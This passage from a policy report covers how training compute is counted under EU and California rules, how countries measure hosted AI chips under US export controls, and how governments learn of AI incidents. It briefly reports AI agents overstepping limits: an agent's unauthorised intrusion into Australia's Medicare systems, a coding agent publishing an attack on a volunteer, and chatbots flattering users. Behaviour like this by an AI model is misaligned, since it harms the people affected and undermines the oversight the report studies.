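P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trained on. The six is the approximate number of operations for each parameter and token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, takes about four.

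One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is almost the same as the result for the 35% case above, and the developer would not need to know the utilisation to calculate it.

The approximation is meant for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those P should count only the active ones. The formula also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because the model may generate many attempts for every one it learns from, and generating an attempt takes only forward passes. If the trillion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts, that would take roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, not counting the compute used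 to learn from them.

The two methods give different totals when the developer saves memory by recomputation. The forward pass produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a great deal of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Redoing the whole forward pass once adds two operations to the six, which increases the total by a third. The chips would then perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train the trillion-parameter model, while the formula would still give 9 × 10^25.

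Repeating some steps more than once takes more compute. A developer might correctly declare 10^25 FLOP to the Commission when its chips had run 1.5 × 10^25. The EU threshold applies only above 10^25, so the declared figure would fall just outside the rule even though the chips had run 50% more operations than the threshold. The case for counting recomputation is stronger in California, because the statute refers to the computing power "used" to train the model, and the repeated steps did use computing power. An inspector comparing a declaration with records from the chips would also have to distinguish a gap caused by recomputation from one caused by a second, undeclared training run.

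### One model, three totals

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that exclusions like the Commission's encourage developers to game the count. They would count all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, including teacher models, recomputation and discarded branches of training. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 was partly distilled.

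They praised the Commission's draft guidelines for counting the compute used to train teacher models. The final text of July 2025 excludes that compute and counts only what is used to generate private data with the teacher, which partly reopens the loophole they most wanted closed.

The invented figures below show how much the rules can matter for a single model. All amounts are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

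| Activity | Amount | Commission | California's text | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | 1.0 | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Recomputation | 2.0 | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Training the teacher model | 4.0 | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Abandoned training branches | 0.8 | No | Probably not | Yes |
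| Safety testing | 0.2 | No | No | No |
| **Total** | | **8.5** | **7.5 to 10.5** | **15.3** |

The model is above the EU's threshold in every column. It could be above or below California's threshold of 10^26, depending on how the developer reads one sentence of the statute. If California adopted the researchers' method, the model would be far above that threshold, without any change to the model or the number in the law.

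### The argument over training compute as a proxy

Training compute is only an indirect measure of how dangerous a model is, and its critics think the connection is getting weaker. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points to capability that appears after training. A developer can let a model reason for longer, choose the best of many attempts, or connect it to tools and memory so that it works as an agent. A developer can also compress abilities that once needed a data centre into a model that runs on a personal computer. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass takes perhaps 10^24 if it does more work when it runs. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the 10^26 thresholds elsewhere.

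Distillation weakens the connection in a similar way, because a student model can acquire much of its teacher's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose a developer trains a teacher above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, keeps it in the laboratory and sells a student trained with 5 × 10^25. The teacher makes the company a frontier developer, but under California's law it is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models below the threshold. If the student caused a death, the company could lawfully keep it out of the state's register.

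Thresholds also depend on the assumption, which *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) makes explicit, that somewhat larger models will be acceptable if smaller ones have been. For example, a regulator who has found models trained with up to 10^24 FLOP acceptable might suppose that those trained with up to 10^25 are too. That may be reasonable for ordinary language models, whose performance rises fairly predictably with training compute. It is much less reasonable for agents that depend on reasoning and planning while they run, and it fails when a new technique achieves the same results with far less training. A count of training operations also would not have recorded the tools and missing safeguards behind the Medicare intrusion.

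Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these limits. Casper and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler, who favour compute because it correlates with capability and risk, can be measured early, and can be checked by outsiders. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one for now, because it reflects both model size and the amount of data in a single number. Tests of dangerous abilities are more informative, but developers can run them properly only once a model exists, and regulators first need to know which developers to ask. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) base a possible treaty on the size of training runs, though they describe size as only sometimes a proxy for risk. They expect that agreements may eventually have to cover later training and the running of models.

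Compute is useful as a first filter, and Ansari agrees that thresholds should be kept as a pre-screen. The EU's system comes closest to using compute this way, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models. In California the compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the state has no comparable way to cover a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations. Missing such models is therefore a more serious problem there than in the EU.

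Europe has the opposite problem, because its threshold catches too many models. According to Ansari's paper on hardware, frontier training compute doubles about every six months, which would make it ten times larger in about 20 months. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would soon pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite requests from experts and EU governments. The Commission had listed a review among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

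That would match the threshold in California, New York and South Korea, but it would remove models between 10^25 and 10^26 from the presumption and end their automatic duty to report incidents. The same threshold would still cover different models in different places as long as the counting rules differed.

The Commission can change its threshold by a delegated act, a legal instrument for amending details of a law. California's Department of Technology reviews the state's law every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The department may suggest new definitions, according to a California Assembly analysis, but only the Legislature can adopt them. Thresholds that match one year could easily differ the next.

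### What a common standard would have to settle

A common standard would need an agreed answer for every row of the table of invented figures. It would also have to define utilisation and peak speed, say how to treat operations of different precision, and set a margin of error, with a rule for estimates whose margin includes the threshold. The simplest rule would cover any developer whose upper estimate exceeds the threshold. Some developers would then have a reason to measure better, because a more precise estimate could free them from the duties.

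Models built from existing models need their own counting rule. Casper and colleagues would exclude the compute used to produce free, openly available resources, because anyone can build on them and they are often poorly documented. They would still count it if the developer itself had released the resource within roughly the previous six months, to prevent developers from publishing a partly trained model and restarting the count at zero. California counts the compute from the original training run, and the Commission counts the compute used to produce existing weights that a provider builds into its model.

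Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. The Commission excludes safety tests but counts any compute that directly changes the model's parameters, which includes refusal training. California counts all fine-tuning. Counting refusal training could give a developer just below a threshold a small reason to do less of it. But if safety work is exempt, a company can describe ordinary improvements as safety work to keep them out of the count.

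They also suggest separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would be enough to trigger a law. Machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computing, while data written by people is expensive and takes none, so a developer can shift spending from one to the other. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047, the Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to a new model only if training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A developer could have avoided the bill by staying below either figure. The bill also set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, but SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning.

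Of the seven principles, itemised reporting is the most useful for comparing countries. If a developer reported its pre-training, fine-tuning, synthetic data, recomputation and teacher models separately, with its assumptions, each government could add up the items its own law includes. Countries could then keep different thresholds and still convert one another's records. A single total doesn't allow this, even when given to two significant figures. The drawback is that an itemised report reveals a good deal about how a company builds its models, both to the regulator and to anyone who steals the file.

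No international body appears to be drafting such a standard. In 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of only two public sets of counting guidelines: the Commission's draft and an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. The Forum's brief let developers leave out the compute used to train a teacher model, and the Commission's final version does too. Erben and colleagues have proposed a detailed framework for measuring and updating the EU's threshold, but it covers only training. The Commission's guidelines are the closest thing to an official method. They do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them and has promised to revise them as practice develops.

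## How can countries compare the computing capacity they host?

Adding up a whole country's computing capacity is harder than adding up the operations in one developer's training run, because dozens of companies may own chips in the country and rent them to customers abroad. In 2023 the OECD warned in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* that no country had data on its national AI computing capacity. Researchers have since mapped where cloud companies rent out AI chips, and the United States and Malaysia have moved to collect records of the chips themselves. But these sources use different units and assign the same chips to different countries.

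### Chips, FLOP/s, TPP and megawatts

The simplest measure is a count of chips, but it ignores differences in speed. Analysts therefore often convert chips into equivalents of one well-known model, usually the Nvidia H100. Countries can also measure capacity in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which requires no reference chip, but the figure depends on the precision of the numbers used in the calculations.

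US export controls get around this by multiplying speed by bit length. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the definition of total processing performance (TPP) in words, which comes to:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

The 2 is there because each multiply-accumulate is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The speed is the chip's theoretical peak. An H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half, so the TPP is the same. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs.

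The table describes one site with 1,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips in each unit.

| Unit | The site's capacity | What the unit leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000 | How fast each chip is |
| H100 equivalents | About 2,270, converted by TPP | Any difference that the conversion ignores, such as memory |
| FLOP/s | 2.25 × 10^18 at 16 bits | The precision, unless somebody states it |
| Aggregate TPP | 36 million | Memory, the network between the chips, and how busy they are |
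| Power | About 1.8 megawatts, before cooling | The number and type of chips |

Because TPP omits memory, the H100 and the H200 have the same TPP even though the H200 has more memory and reads it faster, which helps it run large models. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, relies on TPP but did not think it was enough when it changed its rules on chip sales to China. In January, BIS (2026) agreed to consider some of these sales case by case, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

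Governments can check electricity use most easily because it is already metered. But an eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts and a B200 server about 14, so a megawatt can run roughly 12 million TPP of the older chips or 20 million of the newer ones. Cooling, storage and idle machines widen the range. Tom's Hardware considered it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of AI chips from power consumption alone, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Reserved power is an even worse guide. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, gave the example of a site that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50.

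### One data centre, four countries

Suppose a Singaporean company owns 10,000 Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them all to a Chinese developer. Officials could count the chips towards Malaysia's total by location, Singapore's by owner, China's by customer or the United States' by chip supplier.

Which country to count the capacity under depends on the purpose of the comparison. Malaysia supplies the electricity and can send in inspectors, and Singapore can give orders to the owner. Someone who wants to know which country's developers could train a large model needs to know the customer's country, and someone studying dependence on foreign technology needs to know the supplier's.

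Any of these methods gives a correct world total if every country uses it. Adding two simpler sites shows what happens when countries use different methods. One has 2,000 chips in Singapore that Singaporeans own and use, and the other has 30,000 chips in China that Chinese companies own and use.

| How each country counts | Malaysia | Singapore | China | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by territory | 10,000 | 2,000 | 30,000 | 42,000 |
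| All by owner | 0 | 12,000 | 30,000 | 42,000 |
| All by customer | 0 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 42,000 |
| Malaysia by territory, Singapore by owner, China by customer | 10,000 | 12,000 | 40,000 | 62,000 |
| Malaysia by owner, Singapore and China by territory | 0 | 2,000 | 30,000 | 32,000 |

The total of 62,000 includes the Malaysian site three times and the total of 32,000 omits it, though no official made a mistake.

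Computing capacity in one data centre may have owners from two countries, because a tenant can own the servers while a landlord owns the building. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, is a tenant in Malaysian data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The customer may also rent through a subsidiary. In such cases, US guidance of May 2026 goes by where the parent company has its headquarters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a company with its headquarters in China needs a licence for advanced chips even if the subsidiary receiving them is elsewhere. A statistician who used the address on the rental contract would instead count the customer under the subsidiary's country.

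### Surveys of cloud providers

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu compared three of these methods: territory, owner and chip supplier. They surveyed nine cloud companies that together have about 70% of the global market. Their unit of analysis was the cloud region, a cluster of large, connected data centres that a company offers to customers as one location.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports 132 cloud regions with AI chips, in 33 countries. In 24 of those countries, customers could rent chips suited to training, and in the other nine only chips suited to running finished models. The EU hosted 27 of the regions, the United States 26 and China 22. When the regions are counted by owner instead of location, US companies ran 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely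 excluded*. At least 61 of the US companies' regions must therefore be outside the United States. Only the United States and China host AI chips from domestic suppliers, according to Sherwood News.

The study did not count by customer, and public data would not have allowed it, because cloud companies don't publish who their customers are. The companies do know where a job runs, and some already let customers restrict processing to a chosen region, as Ansari describes.

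The larger weakness of counting regions is that a region with a few racks counts as much as one with 100,000 chips. The EU has one more region than the United States, but that doesn't show which has more capacity. The reported number of countries also varies, with The Decoder giving 32 and Deloitte's *Tech sovereignty* giving 34.

The OECD worked with some of the same researchers on an official method. According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, a 2023 pilot covered six companies and found 187 cloud regions, with or without AI chips, in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD members hosted public cloud chips suited to training, four had only weaker ones, and the rest had none.

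The current version, described in the OECD's *AI compute*, automatically queries the interfaces that cloud companies provide for customers. It now counts "availability zones", which are smaller than regions, and places each zone in a tier according to its best chip. A zone with one A100, which Nvidia released in 2020, is in the same top tier as a zone full of B300s, each with more than ten times the A100's TPP. The OECD acknowledges that its data show whether a chip is available but not how many there are.

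An analyst also cannot compare the OECD's editions to find a trend, because the number of companies covered went from six to nine to seven. The current list omits Huawei, Oracle and the AI cloud company CoreWeave, though the OECD plans to add them. A country that relies mainly on Huawei's cloud could appear to have lost its AI capacity even if its actual capacity had not changed.

Africa and South America have the thinnest coverage. Hawkins and colleagues found public cloud AI chips in only one country on each continent, South Africa and Brazil. But a count of zero for a country means only that none of nine large companies offers AI chips there. The country may still have a university cluster or a small local provider, and the researchers caution that small providers may add meaningfully to their home markets. The surveys also exclude government machines and companies' private clusters, so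 they leave out much of the capacity that the biggest developers use. In absolute terms, that omission is probably largest for the United States and China.

Other researchers have tried to measure size. Epoch AI, a research institute, catalogues individual large clusters, including private ones, from public information. Its list omits clusters that nobody has disclosed or spotted, so it is weakest where companies publish least. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* weighted 775 data-centre projects outside the United States by the money invested in them, as a proxy for compute, and found that US companies operate 48% of the total, which the paper calls an initial estimate. Investment is an imperfect proxy because it also pays for land, buildings and power lines, whose prices differ between countries.

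### The US rule of November 2026

Since 2023, the United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, wherever they operate. The rules on renting were less clear, and Chinese companies appeared able to rent time on the same chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Imports of chips to the region rose sharply.

A BIS interim final rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies while BIS collects public comments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China (National Law Review, 2026). Subsidiaries of those companies count too.

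An operator would pass the limit with 758 H100 chips, 334 B200s or five 72-chip racks of B200s. At full speed on 16-bit numbers, that capacity would take about five months to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations and more than four years to reach California's 10^26. The limit is therefore far below what a company needs to complete the largest training runs in a reasonable time. It applies to "linked data centres" as a group, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one customer's chips among several buildings.

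BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already covered data centres where such a company remotely uses more than half of the total compute. The two tests can give different results. A site with 500 H100s, all rented to a Chinese company, is below the 12 million limit but meets the 50% test. A site with 100,000 chips that rents 2% of them to the same company is above the limit but does not meet the 50% test.

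The chip seller must find out who the data centre's customers are, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from a permitted country if it trains models for a Chinese company. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, but requires a report on each such arrangement.

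A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, under different exceptions. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips in the five countries without a licence if the supplier reports to BIS every month. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that this exemption does not lift the 12 million limit, so an American cloud company in Malaysia must still track how much computing power it rents to Chinese customers. It does not have to do this in Virginia, because the rule does not cover chips that never leave the United States.

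The rule's predecessor, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, counted differently. It gave most countries a default allowance of 790 million TPP, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), which is about 50,000 H100s. This allowance counts chips by territory. The rule also required some approved companies to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, which counts them by owner. The government never enforced that rule, and the new one formally rescinds it. US rules have therefore used three methods of attribution within two years, and records from one would need considerable work to be comparable with records from another.

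BIS may also have exceeded its powers. WilmerHale notes that the agency used to advise that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and that it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. If a court struck down this part of the rule, the customer records would lose their legal basis.

### Malaysia's plan and Europe's energy reports

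Malaysia has 117 approved data-centre projects, 55 of them operating, but no law requires operators to say who uses them. Industry estimates in The Straits Times suggest that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Since July 2025, the government has required permits to send US-made AI chips out of Malaysia, but it does not require a licence to bring them in.

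On 12 November, after allegations that companies were using Malaysia to get restricted chips to China, Johari announced that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and how many graphics processing units (GPUs, the main type of AI chip) they import. Johari later said that the requirement would apply only to GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The Digital Ministry expects to bring a bill to parliament in 2027.

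That narrowing would suit enforcement of the US rules but spoil the figures as a measure of capacity. A Malaysian site full of Chinese-made chips would declare its electricity and no GPUs. The total would also change whenever Washington revised its list of controlled chips. And imports are a flow, while capacity is a stock:

chips installed = chips imported − chips re-exported − chips retired

Johari has said that some tenants imported GPUs and later re-exported them, so the correction could be large. Permits for outgoing chips should provide part of that correction, but only for shipments whose exporters applied for a permit.

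The EU collects its figures for environmental reasons. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power report their energy use, water use and other data to a European database every year. A site with roughly 400 H100s would meet that threshold, about half the number that triggers the US rule. But the database also includes ordinary web and office servers, and nobody can tell from a site's electricity use whether an AI developer or a bank is renting it.

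### Export-control records as statistics

The American monthly reports are the closest thing to a proper statistical record. Each one lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An official with all the reports could add up shipments by territory, owner or supplier in a single unit. The reports cover only US-headquartered recipients in five countries, from November 2026 onward. Licence applications would add other buyers in those countries, but not chips that arrived earlier.

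Records about customers would be less useful. A seller only has to establish whether Chinese companies rent more than 12 million TPP at a site, so sites where they rent 1 million and 11 million could look the same. Customers also have a reason to hide. If the records showed Chinese companies renting half as much compute in 2027, the companies might be using less computing power, or they might have switched to Chinese-made chips or data centres in the United States, or found better front companies, and readers could not tell which from the records.

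Some of the objections from host countries are practical. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," Johari told parliament on 1 December, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reported, and he asked Washington for a list of buyers. He had already argued that the United States, as the producer, should vet buyers and tell Malaysia which companies were bringing chips in, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Under the new rule, BIS could soon know more about new chips in Malaysia than the Malaysian government does. Singaporean authorities complained that they received "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts during a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

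Operators' contracts also require them to keep their customers' identities confidential, and a landlord that provides only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said the priority should be a secure channel for operators to report without exposing commercial information.

CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the US chip restrictions could reduce Malaysia's growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027 in the worst case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*, while analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expected American cloud companies to gain ground because they qualify for the exemption. The rule would then change the ownership figures in the reports it requires.

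Malaysia has said that it will comply. But the US Commerce Department has said that it might respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). A host government that accurately published a high figure for Chinese customers could be supplying evidence against itself. This discourages accurate statistics, and I know of no safeguard against it in the rule.

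China's government has long condemned US chip controls as an abuse of national security and an attempt to apply American law abroad, so it has little reason to accept figures based on them. Under the new rule, BIS would learn about the capacity Chinese companies rent in other countries, while China would get no matching information about American companies. China also holds the records such a count would most lack, which cover the chips in China, including those made by Chinese companies.

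An international count would probably work better if each government reported the number and model of AI chips at sites in its own country, whoever made them. Every data centre stands in one country, whose government has the power to demand the records, and no state would have to accept another's export rules to take part. Central banks faced a similar problem with international lending, and they publish one series by the location of a bank's office and another by the location of its parent's headquarters. Compute statistics could do the same if each site's record also named the owner and the main customers' parent companies, though few governments could supply the customer information today.

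## How does one government learn of an incident at a company in another?

A government can update its table of data centres once a year without losing much, but news of an incident is most useful in the first hours or days, while other governments can still check their own systems for the same weakness. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the time between someone detecting a software flaw and someone exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Even if the true time were a hundred times longer, it would have run out well before OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

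### The routes in late 2026

The simplest route is for the company to tell the affected government. Some governments require this of foreign companies. For example, an American developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office if the model poses systemic risk. In most other places, the company decides whether to report, when, and to whom.

In Australia, contact with OpenAI's leadership didn't make up for the missing rule. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about three weeks after OpenAI had found the intrusion. The government received its first formal notice in the email a week later. Altman later acknowledged "problems related to protocols", according to *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report by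 Știrile ProTV that draws on the BBC.

Direct notice also tends to reach only the victim. Another government with a similar portal learns of the flaw only if the victim passes the warning on or the company publishes enough detail to be useful.

A company and a government can also agree beforehand to share information. In October 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement with Singapore that covers technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, The Straits Times reported. It doesn't give Singapore priority access to unreleased models, though the Medicare agent was running on one. An agreement like this creates working relationships before anything goes wrong, but it covers only one company and one country, so connecting ten governments with ten developers would take a hundred agreements.

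Regulators can pass reports to one another. Within the EU, a national authority that receives a report of a serious incident under Article 73 of the AI Act must notify the Commission immediately. Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, but allows them to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Commission could use this route to warn a foreign regulator about stolen model weights or to share the training-compute estimates it receives from developers. But the article only permits the exchange, so a country with an arrangement still has no right to a particular report.

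California's narrower law lets the state share incident reports with its Legislature, its Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. A report filed in California would probably have to go through the US federal government to reach the Australian government, and neither the state nor the federal government would have to pass it on.

The United States and China agreed on their own channel in September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Washington announced a channel for AI incidents on 25 September, along with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Beijing's statement a day later used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned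 another exchange by November.

Three practical matters remain undefined: which events should trigger a message, who staffs each end, and how soon the other side must reply. The trigger may be the hardest to agree on. The criterion in the US guidance on control incidents is whether an agent acted without instructions, while China's cybersecurity measures grade incidents by scale. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese server and did little damage, US agencies could classify the event as a control incident, and Chinese agencies could consider it too small to report.

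The US government may also have no incident information to share. American developers have no general federal duty to report control incidents, and reports under California's rules go to the state government. What federal officials can tell other governments therefore depends heavily on companies notifying them voluntarily.

### What Australia and Singapore asked for

Australia responded to the Medicare case with a rapid review run by the Prime Minister's department with the cyber agencies, the Office of AI, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but did not release the report or its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

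Headlines made Australia's plan for mandatory AI incident reporting sound firmer than it was. Recommendation 3 says that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" covering, among other things, misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. In The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Prime Minister Albanese described this as mandatory reporting and said it would form part of an AI bill that his government plans to introduce next year. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the recommendations themselves set no rule or start date. Ten days later, the regulator that would enforce the duty was still being planned, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026).

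Prompt reporting is one of six obligations that the government will consider for AI companies, according to a summary of The Guardian's coverage by the Ukrainian outlet UA.News. Companies would also have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- publish their safety frameworks;
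- respond to changes in standards and rules.

Albanese also said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would prescribe a proper way to notify the government, HeadTopics reported. That would address the problem with the public mailbox. The length and starting point of the reporting period were still unclear.

A reporting deadline wouldn't make companies discover incidents any sooner. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, calls for companies to send regular updates on their evaluations, covering the paths that agents take as well as whether they finish the task. This might help, because a company that had to describe those paths every few months would have a reason to look at them.

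Singapore asked for faster notice and a wider scope. On 13 October, Shanmugam called for immediate notice. Two days later, OpenAI's Lehane promised to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore immediately once the company was "confident" that it had identified an incident. He did not commit to a timeline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

This promise differs from the request in two ways. It covers only organisations that an incident affects, so Singapore could still learn of an intrusion in Australia from the news. It also counts time from when OpenAI becomes confident, which only OpenAI can observe. The company identified the Medicare intrusion by 12 August and wrote to Australia 29 days later. Lehane conceded that this was too slow, but the public record doesn't show how many of those days passed before the company became confident.

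He argues for waiting because governments disagree on how much investigation should come first. An early warning can waste staff time, such as a weekend spent looking for an intrusion that never happened. But one report doesn't have to satisfy every government. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. A government that prefers more analysis can wait for the final report.

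### Eight questions for escalating an incident

Immediate notice of everything to everyone would bury the important cases, so somebody has to decide which incidents concern other countries. The most detailed proposal comes from Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. They reviewed California's law, the EU rules and reporting systems in fields such as health, finance and aviation, and found 27 features of an incident that might matter. They kept those that bear on the decision, have a precedent elsewhere, and can be assessed with the information people would realistically have. An assessor answers the resulting eight questions in order:

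1. Was an AI system a causal factor? The assessor also records a level of confidence. A doubtful case stays in the process while somebody investigates.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no field, not even the military, although some laws do.
3. Has one of three emergencies occurred? The emergencies are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the loss of a dangerous model's weights without confirmed containment; and a developer's lack of confirmed ability to correct or shut down its system. Any of them means immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
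4. Does the incident belong to a pattern? Incidents with a common root cause count together if they happen close enough in time. The window is about 30 days for a shared technical cause such as the same model, 60 for a similar setting such as companion chatbots, and 90 for a behaviour that different models have in common, such as flattering users.
5. Has harm occurred in a recognised category, and is it severe or catastrophic, the top two levels of a five-level scale? If so, the incident escalates.
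6. Does the response need other countries? Confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions is enough for escalation. If the harm is in one jurisdiction but still spreading across a border, the incident escalates when containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible. Otherwise it becomes an alert.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, the incident escalates even though it has stopped spreading.
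8. Was it a near miss that would have been severe or catastrophic, with a failure that could affect other developers or countries? If so, it becomes an alert.

Escalation calls for an international mobilisation, while an alert offers other governments information or help. The assessor discards everything else, though a national authority may still follow it up.

The researchers then walked ten real incidents through the questions, along with invented variants of each.

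| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | A distinct, severe event with a clear role for AI |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including minors, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | Harm across borders; regulators in 12 jurisdictions investigated |
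| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss; other platforms could have the same flaw |
| Users of several chatbots suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm, including deaths, with a cross-border path |
| A coding agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its work | Alert | One victim, but the behaviour could spread |
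| Indian police disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI systems to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert police to a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI had not caused the harm |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news | Escalate | High combined severity of linked incidents |
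| The Pravda network planted propaganda for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate | High combined severity, and damage that is hard to undo |

These results show how the rules work but can't show how often they are right, because the researchers chose the incidents, partly to test difficult cases, and had no independent verdicts to compare the results with. The Pravda case is part of the Russian influence campaign listed just above it, so there are fewer than ten separate cases. The researchers accept that other assessors might have judged some of them differently.

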